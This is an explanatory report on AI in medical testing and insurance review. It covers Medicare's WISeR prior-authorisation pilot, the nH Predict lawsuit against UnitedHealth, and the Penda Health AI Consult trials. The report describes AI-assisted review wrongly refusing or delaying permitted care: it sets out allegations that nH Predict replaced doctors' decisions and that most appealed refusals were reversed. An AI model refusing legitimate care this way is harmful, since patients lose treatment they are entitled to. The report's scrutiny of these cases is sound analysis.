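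Accounting for radiation could change whether an AI should recommend a CT scan or an MRI. If a CT scan caused one cancer in every 2,000 patients, and the health system would pay $300,000 to prevent each cancer, the radiation would add $150 to the cost of each scan. An MRI avoids this risk but usually costs more, so an AI that considers only prices will tend to choose the CT.

A cascade of follow-up care could do the same. If one scan in ten led to $1,200 of follow-up for a harmless finding, that would add another $120 per scan on average. For some tests, such as electrocardiograms before cataract surgery, the follow-up can cost far more than the test itself. SDBench probably understates this problem, because its gatekeeper generates results that fit the case and so may produce few misleading ones.

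SDBench also leaves out waiting time: every result arrives immediately, so ordering one test at a time saves money without delaying the diagnosis. In a clinic, each round of tests may mean another appointment. When doctors suspect meningitis, they order several tests at once and often start treatment before the results arrive, because a delay of hours can be fatal.

A test can also use a slot that another patient needs. Suppose the scanner is full, and the patient who loses the slot would have gained 0.12 in accuracy from the same scan. That gain is worth $2,400, or $900 after subtracting the scan's $1,500 price. If that patient never gets another slot, the $900 is lost, and the first patient's scan costs $2,400 in total ($1,500 plus $900), more than the $1,600 it is worth to the first patient. When the scanner is idle at night, the extra cost is zero.

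A hospital could add these costs to the price of each test before giving the price list to an AI system. Radiation and follow-up costs change slowly, so the hospital could estimate them once and review them occasionally. The value of a scanner slot changes by the hour, so the system would need access to the scanner's bookings.

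## What has happened where AI is used to refuse care as unnecessary?

Insurers already use AI in prior authorisation to enforce rules against low-value care. The largest new example is Medicare's six-state pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which began in January 2026. An older example is nH Predict, which estimates how much care patients need after leaving hospital and is the subject of a lawsuit against UnitedHealth.

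Nearly all the care in both cases is treatment, not testing. WISeR covers 41 types of service. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, lists nerve stimulation, steroid injections, back and neck surgery, skin substitutes, and a few urological and orthopaedic procedures. An insurer could check requests for scans in the same way, with the same risks of delay and wrong refusal. But the harm from refusing a test is harder to see than the harm from refusing treatment, because a patient who is refused a scan may not learn for years that it would have shown a tumour.

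### From the request to the appeal

Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a Medicare patient a steroid injection for back pain. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the process has these steps:

1. The doctor sends a request to the technology company that handles reviews in Ohio.
2. The company uses its software to help check the request against Medicare's existing coverage criteria, which the pilot did not change.
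3. If the company wants to refuse, a licensed clinician must first confirm that the request does not meet the criteria. CMS sets no such condition for approvals.
4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company.

A doctor can also skip the request, but a clinician at the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

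Unlike resubmitting a request, a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the service and billed for it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Someone therefore has to risk the full cost before an independent person looks at the case. If the same rule applied to a $1,500 scan, many hospitals would probably not take that risk for a patient who couldn't pay.

### How the companies earn their money

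CMS calculates each company's share of the savings separately for each refusal and pays nothing for approvals. It starts with the average amount Medicare spends on the refused service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's quality.

CMS has tried to stop the payment system from rewarding wrong refusals. A company gets at most one payment per patient for a given service and covers the cost of every repeat review. According to the National Law Review, it earns nothing if the doctor resubmits the request and gets it approved within 120 days, and CMS takes the payment back if the doctor wins an appeal.

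These penalties work only if doctors challenge most wrong refusals. Suppose a refusal earns the company $100, and a challenge that succeeds costs it that payment plus $30 for the second review. If doctors successfully challenge a share r of the wrong refusals, each wrong refusal earns the company an average of

100 × (1 − r) − 30 × r

dollars. This is positive unless r is above 77%. The real amounts will differ, but when few doctors challenge refusals, the main protection is CMS's own supervision. CMS says it audits decisions regularly, and it can cut payments for inaccurate or late ones or remove a company from the pilot.

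Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing by refusing care. Fee-for-service gives clinics a reason to provide too much care. Paying reviewers for each refusal instead leaves that incentive in place and gives reviewers a reason to refuse too much.

### What happened in the six states

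The government argues that Medicare pays for a lot of care that doesn't help patients. CMS cited an estimate that about 25% of US health spending is waste, and chose services for review that it considers prone to fraud, waste or low value. Private Medicare plans already use AI for such reviews. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that federal health officials said prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs.

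Use of the targeted services fell in the six pilot states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington). Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared these states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from 2024 to mid-2026. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that in the first six months, patients had 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere. Use of the other targeted services fell by nearly 20%. Levin-Scherz adds that use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it likely that the pilot caused the drop.

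Levin-Scherz points out that the records also include people with other insurance, so the effect on Medicare patients may be larger. If half of the injections went to people outside the pilot and their care did not change, a 15% overall fall would mean a 30% fall among people in the pilot.

Neprash said the study's team could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary." The study also can't separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorisation, since both were introduced at the same time. Human reviewers working without software might have had the same effect.

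Some of the missing care may only have been delayed. Hanson describes an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. If every patient waited an extra four weeks from January onwards, four weeks' worth of procedures would take place after the end of the 26-week study, reducing the count by 15% even if no request were refused. This would also explain why the fall was greatest in the first three months. But the study found that use stayed below normal from April to June, which a steady delay would not cause, so delay is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

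CMS's own letters confirm that the start went badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued to obtain them, and Hanson reports what CMS told four of the six companies between January and March:

| Company and state | Problem that CMS raised |
|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit for an initial decision was three days |
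| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working a month after its original opening date |

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review. The letters show delay and disorder, but not the share of requests the companies refused or how individual patients fared. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that lawmakers asked CMS for more information in June.

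In a critical article for EFF, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes that about 1,000 pages of records, including complaints from doctors, show widespread delays and denials and contain reports of patient harm. Doctors and patients described the pilot to Tahir as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, points out that CMS announced the pilot within days of celebrating a pledge by private insurers to cut back on prior authorisation. Reports of harm are a good reason to investigate, but nobody can calculate a rate of harm without knowing how many requests the companies handled.

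CMS is considering "gold carding", which would exempt doctors from review if their requests nearly always meet the criteria. This would reduce paperwork and leave reviewers more time for doubtful cases.

The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, but Congress could stop it sooner. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. In June a House committee voted to cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate rejected an attempt to repeal it, by 50 votes to 46. The temporary spending law that has kept the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

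### The nH Predict lawsuit

nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the new one will need, such as the number of days in a nursing facility. It belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews such care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Patients and bereaved families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth let the software decide in place of doctors.

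The lead plaintiff in the UnitedHealth AI-denial lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

UnitedHealth Group denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as an aid to planning care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

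The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) allowed two of the seven claims against UnitedHealth to continue. Both rest on UnitedHealth's insurance documents, which told members that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The judge dismissed the other claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. Patients normally have to complete a four-level appeals process before going to court, but the judge waived this requirement. The plaintiffs had alleged that UnitedHealth made the process futile by issuing a new refusal after each successful appeal and paying the few insurance claims that got near the end.

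At that stage a judge must treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the ruling did not confirm any of them. The table gives the status of the main points.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| Care coordinators use nH Predict for patients in nursing facilities | UnitedHealth accepts this |
| Refusals of care after hospital more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019 | A Senate investigation found this |
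| nH Predict decided coverage in place of doctors | Alleged; UnitedHealth denies it |
| Staff had to follow its estimates or risk dismissal | Alleged |
| More than 90% of refusals were reversed on appeal | Alleged |
| Refusals led to worse illness, injury or death | Alleged |

The Senate's finding is the strongest evidence against UnitedHealth, but it doesn't show that the software caused the increase in refusals. The company handed the reviews to naviHealth and started using nH Predict at the same time, in July 2019, and a stricter reviewer could have refused more care without any software. A higher refusal rate also doesn't show which refusals were wrong.

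The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) could produce better evidence. Issued in March, it requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code. The court postponed the question of whether the tool decides coverage. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in September, allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and required both sides to propose new deadlines. An earlier order, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), gave the plaintiffs until the end of December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Both dates may now be delayed.

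### Who must make the refusal

Several laws now require a clinician to take part in decisions to refuse care. Since 2024, a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review a case before a Medicare Advantage plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. CMS guidance from February 2024 allows plans to use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but not to end coverage based on that prediction alone.

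California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision. An insurer's software also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. Texas has since banned automated systems from refusing care, in whole or in part. Arizona requires the reviewer to use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on somebody else's recommendation.

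These state laws leave large gaps. As the Minnesota judge explained, the Medicare Act exempts Medicare Advantage plans from state laws other than those on licensing or solvency, so California's law probably can't protect a member of such a plan. This exemption is also why the nH Predict case depends so heavily on what UnitedHealth promised its members, and an insurer that had promised less might have been harder to sue. Texas and Arizona are both in the WISeR pilot, but their laws cover state-regulated insurers, not traditional Medicare.

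### A reviewer with one second

It is much easier for a law to make clinicians sign off on refusals than to make them consider each case carefully. Suppose software marks 1,000 requests for refusal, 100 of which should be approved, and a doctor must sign off on each refusal. The doctor could meet that requirement in 17 minutes by spending one second on each request, but would catch none of the mistakes. Spending ten minutes on each would take about four working weeks and might catch most of them.

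Patients allege something similar in a separate case against the insurer Cigna. According to Potter, they say a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. The allegation does not prove that Cigna did this, but a rule that requires only "review" would do little to prevent such a practice.

Targets can weaken a review even when reviewers have enough time. Potter, a critic of insurers, writes that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the software predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, coordinators who can't refuse care themselves still have a reason to refer a case to a physician for possible refusal on the day the predicted stay ends. The physician may then decide carefully, but only on cases selected because of the software's estimate.

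A better rule would cover how the review happens. It could set a minimum time for each review, ban targets tied to the software's output, and require insurers to report how often reviewers overrule the software. A very low rate could mean either that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking. Regulators could find out which by secretly including some cases that clearly deserve approval.

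### What successful appeals reveal

The "90% error rate" often cited for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit and is the alleged share of *appealed* refusals that were reversed. According to Potter, the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800.

If a is the share of refusals that patients appeal, v the share of appeals that succeed, and e the error rate among refusals that nobody appeals, the overall error rate is

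a × v + (1 − a) × e

An insurer's appeal records give a and v, but not e. The table assumes that every appeal reached the right result, and shows that even then a and v narrow the answer only a little. The second column uses Potter's figures for all Medicare Advantage plans, which refused 3.2 million requests in 2023.

| | nH Predict, as alleged | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals appealed | 0.2% | about 12% |
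| Appeals that succeeded | about 90% | more than 80% |
| Overall error rate if all other refusals were right | 0.2% | about 10% |
| Overall error rate if all other refusals were wrong | almost 100% | about 98% |

The true rate of wrong refusals is probably well below the share of appeals that succeed, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, since the doctor may have sent a missing record afterwards.

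Even so, the Medicare Advantage figures are troubling. At least 300,000 people or requests were refused before the insurer or an outside reviewer reversed the decision, and patients had to wait for care or pay for it in the meantime. Appeals may be an even poorer guide in WISeR, where a doctor has to provide the service before appealing, and for tests, because a patient who is refused a scan doesn't know what it would have found.

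Independent doctors could measure the error rate much better than appeals do by re-examining a random sample of refusals. If 20% of refusals were wrong, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within four percentage points of the true rate. The doctors should also sample approvals. Nobody appeals against an approval, so appeals cannot show how much unnecessary care the insurer still pays for.

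## How can a hospital tell whether the rule is working?

An insurer learns little about its wrong refusals from appeals, because so few patients appeal. A hospital that sets its own rule for tests can learn much more by logging every test the rule withholds and following those patients for months, as long as it starts recording before the rule takes effect.

### Measures that need each other

Each measure in the table can improve while care gets worse.

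| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per 100 patients | Count all orders, including follow-up tests | Falls when doctors skip needed tests |
| Share of tests that change care | Record the doctor's plan before and after each result | Rises when only the sickest patients get tests |
| Missed disease | Follow all patients for a fixed period, including those who had no test | Falls when nobody looks for disease |
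| Time to diagnosis | Count days from the first visit about a symptom | Improves when the hardest cases never reach a diagnosis |
| Clinicians' overrides | Log each time a clinician rejects the advice | Is low when the advice is good, but also when nobody questions it |

The hospital should also calculate each measure separately for groups of patients. Groups with different disease rates can't match on every measure, so a gap between them is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove unfairness.

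It is better to apply the rule to a random half of clinicians and compare the two halves over the same weeks than to compare the months before and after the change. A bad flu season raises testing by itself, so a before-and-after comparison can be misleading.

A target on any one measure encourages gaming. Suppose two departments each cut their testing from 400 to 350 tests per 1,000 patients, so they score the same on a target for the number of tests. One drops 50 routine vitamin D tests, and the other drops 50 scans, 5 of which would have found cancer.

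AI Consult, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads clinicians' notes during visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for serious concerns. Penda had a single target for the tool, which was to reduce the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how managers tracked this share and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%.

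For diagnosis, clearing red alerts was a useful target. Independent physicians found errors in 46.2% of visits that ended on red and 20.5% of those that ended on green. For tests, the colour had little relation to errors, which occurred in 29.4% of red visits and 30.7% of green ones. Few visits ended on red for tests, so the 29.4% figure is imprecise, but there is no sign that clearing those alerts improved testing.

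Patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure too. Patients who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate drugs (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge their care partly by whether they get the medicine they feel they need. If patients feel the same way about tests, a target for patient satisfaction would reward over-ordering.

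The hospital should report over-ordering and under-ordering together, with the uncertainty in each. A manager who reads that testing fell by 5 per 100 patients should also see, in the same place, how much missed disease could have risen.

### Why the saving shows up first

Suppose a trial compares two equal groups of patients, one with the rule and one without. At 80% power and 5% significance, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of patients needed in each group is about

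7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups.

| Change to detect | Patients per group | Time needed at 500 patients a week in total |
|---|---|---|
| Testing falls from 40% to 35% | about 1,500 | 6 weeks |
| Missed diagnoses rise from 0.5% to 0.75% | about 15,600 | 14 months |

The hospital could prove the saving more than a year before it could expect to detect the rise in missed diagnoses. With 1,500 patients per group, the trial would have only about a 14% chance of detecting that rise. Even if the observed rate were 0.5% in both groups, the confidence interval would still include a doubling of that rate. A six-week report that testing fell "with no significant increase in missed disease" would therefore offer almost no reassurance.

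Real trials usually need more patients than this. If the hospital assigns clinicians to the rule, patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each patient adds less information. Allowing for that might raise the numbers by half, to about 2,200 and 23,400 per group. Detecting the same harm within a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients would take ten times as many patients overall.

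Looking only at the withheld tests is much more efficient. In this example, the rule withholds a test from 5 patients in every 100, and all the extra missed diagnoses (0.25 in every 100) occur among those 5. So 5% of the withheld tests would have found disease. If the hospital did 60 of them anyway, chosen at random, it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

### What happened at Penda Health

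The two Penda studies are the best evidence on an LLM assistant in routine care. In the first, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians, and the study compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the software.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Visits for each error avoided |
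|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 11 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 14 |

The evidence is weakest for tests. After adjustment for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients, the reduction in testing errors was about the same size but no longer statistically significant. The rating also counted missing and unneeded tests together. Physicians did find fewer visits in which a key test was missing, and no type of error became more common.

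The physicians saw only the written record, and clinicians with the software wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or a missed diagnosis.

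| | Without AI | With AI | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 2.2% | Not significant |
| Death or hospital admission | 17 patients | 14 patients | Not significant |
| Patients classed as at risk of diabetes | 54% | 50% | Significant |
| At-risk patients who had a diabetes test | 5.8% | 5.1% | Not significant |
| Feverish patients given antibiotics | 79% | 76% | Not significant |
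| Spending on antibiotics per patient | $3.85 | $3.71 | $0.15 lower |

The adjusted estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more, although failure was slightly more common with AI in the raw figures. The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other.

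The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would have required about 16,000 patients per group after allowing for clinicians. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the software safe. The trial found no sign of harm, but Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that it was too small to detect rare severe events. Detecting modest differences in how often those events occur could require more than 100,000 patients.

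Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who heard a murmur in an infant's heart and says she would have missed the possible defect without AI Consult; a specialist confirmed the defect. An earlier diagnosis like this may not affect treatment failure within 14 days, which is one reason to measure time to diagnosis separately.

Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, which was less than the saving on antibiotics. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system. None of the trial's outcomes counted all the tests each group received, so the trial can't show whether the assistant raised or lowered testing overall.

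The diabetes result shows that a fall can be ambiguous. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the software recognised some people who already had diabetes, which would spare them needless screening. But clinicians may also have overlooked people at risk. To find out, the researchers would have had to test a sample of the patients clinicians did not class as at risk.

Overrides were also hard to interpret, because counting them does not show whether the clinician's choice was justified. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

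### Other trials that measured testing

The EAGLE trial of AI for heart tracings counted both extra ultrasound scans and extra diagnoses, so a hospital can judge whether the scans are worthwhile. The Swedish mammography trial also counted both false alarms and interval cancers (those found between screenings), but it needed more than 100,000 women.

Evidence of this kind is scarcer for LLMs. The Nigerian trial mentioned earlier had a useful design, because its laboratory tests can show both when a health worker's plan missed a disease and when it treated one the patient did not have. Bergamaschi and colleagues also cite a prospective study in primary care in which physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI.

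### From silent running to full use

A hospital can introduce a rule in stages, starting with silent running. The software applies the rule to every patient and logs the result, but clinicians don't see it and order tests as usual. The hospital can then look up the results of tests that the rule would have withheld. If 5% of them found treatable disease, the hospital learns that the rule may be too strict before any patient has missed a test because of it. The hospital learns much less about tests that the software would have added, because most of them are never done.

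Running the software silently raises an ethical problem because it can hide urgent alerts from clinicians. In the first Penda study, AI Consult ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. AI Consult had raised several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. Korom and colleagues judged that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. A hospital should therefore keep the silent stage short and have somebody read urgent alerts as they arrive.

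In the next stage, only some clinicians use the tool, and the others serve as a comparison group. This can expose practical faults. At Penda, the software slowed down badly when many clinicians used it at once, and early versions recommended tests that the clinics couldn't do. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in the first month, which could have been due to chance, and by 12.7% after Penda fixed faults and coached clinicians. The first month is therefore a poor guide to a tool's benefits, but the hospital should watch for harm from the first day.

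Small safety checks can also be falsely reassuring. Before these studies, Penda audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no harmful advice. Even with that result, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, which could mean 30 patients a day in a network with 1,000 daily visits. In the later trial, the panel rated 4.2% of the advice in red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, though that sample included only serious alerts from a newer version.

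During limited use, the hospital should review a random sample of withheld tests. If the test is a cheap and harmless blood test, the hospital can offer it anyway. If it is a CT scan, which exposes patients to radiation, the hospital can follow the patients' records for a year instead. If doctors judge from the notes whether a test was needed, two should review each case independently. In the first Penda study, pairs of physicians rated tests on a five-point scale, and their ratings were within one point of each other in only 66% of visits.

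The hospital also needs to decide, before the results come in, which results would make it suspend the rule. Suppose the rule withholds a test when the chance of disease is below 3.5%, and the hospital expects about 1% of those patients to have the disease. It could test 200 of them anyway and suspend the rule if six or more have the disease. If the true rate is 1%, the hospital has about a 2% chance of suspending the rule by mistake. If the true rate is 5%, well above the limit, it has a 94% chance of suspending the rule. Repeating the check with a new sample every month would raise the chance of a mistaken suspension to about 18% over a year, so the hospital should also set the number of checks in advance.

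Someone outside the project should have the power to stop it. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, an independent board reviewed safety, including after the first 1,000 patients, and could recommend suspending the trial. The researchers set no formal stopping rule for efficacy because the software only advised clinicians. That reasoning would be weaker for software that withholds tests, because a clinician can't correct an omission that goes unnoticed.

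The hospital should keep sampling withheld tests even after full introduction. If the supplier changes the model, the new version should go back to silent running, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

### What US and EU rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, dates from 29 January 2026. It is not binding, but it explains how the agency interprets a law that exempts software from device regulation if it meets all four of these conditions:

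- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It uses medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation independently.

Software that reads mammograms or marks polyps is a device. Software that gives a doctor a prioritised list of tests based on the patient's symptoms can be exempt, and so can an alert that advises cancelling a duplicate test. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients is a device, though under separate policies FDA does not enforce the rules for some of it.

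FDA also does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation because only one option is "clinically appropriate", as long as the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a law firm summary, notes that FDA does not define that phrase. One of the agency's examples is software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway. Software that does this for acute back pain after an injury remains under FDA oversight, because the patient may need immediate treatment.

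The guidance does not limit how many tests software may recommend or require developers to measure over-ordering. An exempt assistant could suggest a needless blood panel for every patient, as long as doctors could see the reasons for the suggestion and make their own decision. The guidance warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, which can lead people to follow a wrong suggestion or fail to act without a prompt. It leaves hospitals to count both errors in test ordering when they use exempt products.

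FDA may come to rely more on evidence from actual use. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about regulating devices that use generative AI. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product's release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper's examples of fully autonomous action include starting a set of clinical orders. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the paper does not change current policy. Monitoring after release could detect harms too rare for a trial to detect, but only if hospitals record missed disease as well as the software's visible mistakes.

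The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, keep logs, allow human oversight and meet standards of accuracy. Most of these duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, which include emergency triage. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Existing EU medical device rules apply in the meantime.

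Over-ordering could fall under the Act's duty to manage health risks if, for example, software exposed patients to needless radiation. But the Act doesn't limit unnecessary tests or require a developer to show that a test is worth its cost. The Act is more likely to help in comparing groups of patients. Orrick notes that the amendments widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which may make it easier to check whether a system misses more disease in some groups than in others.
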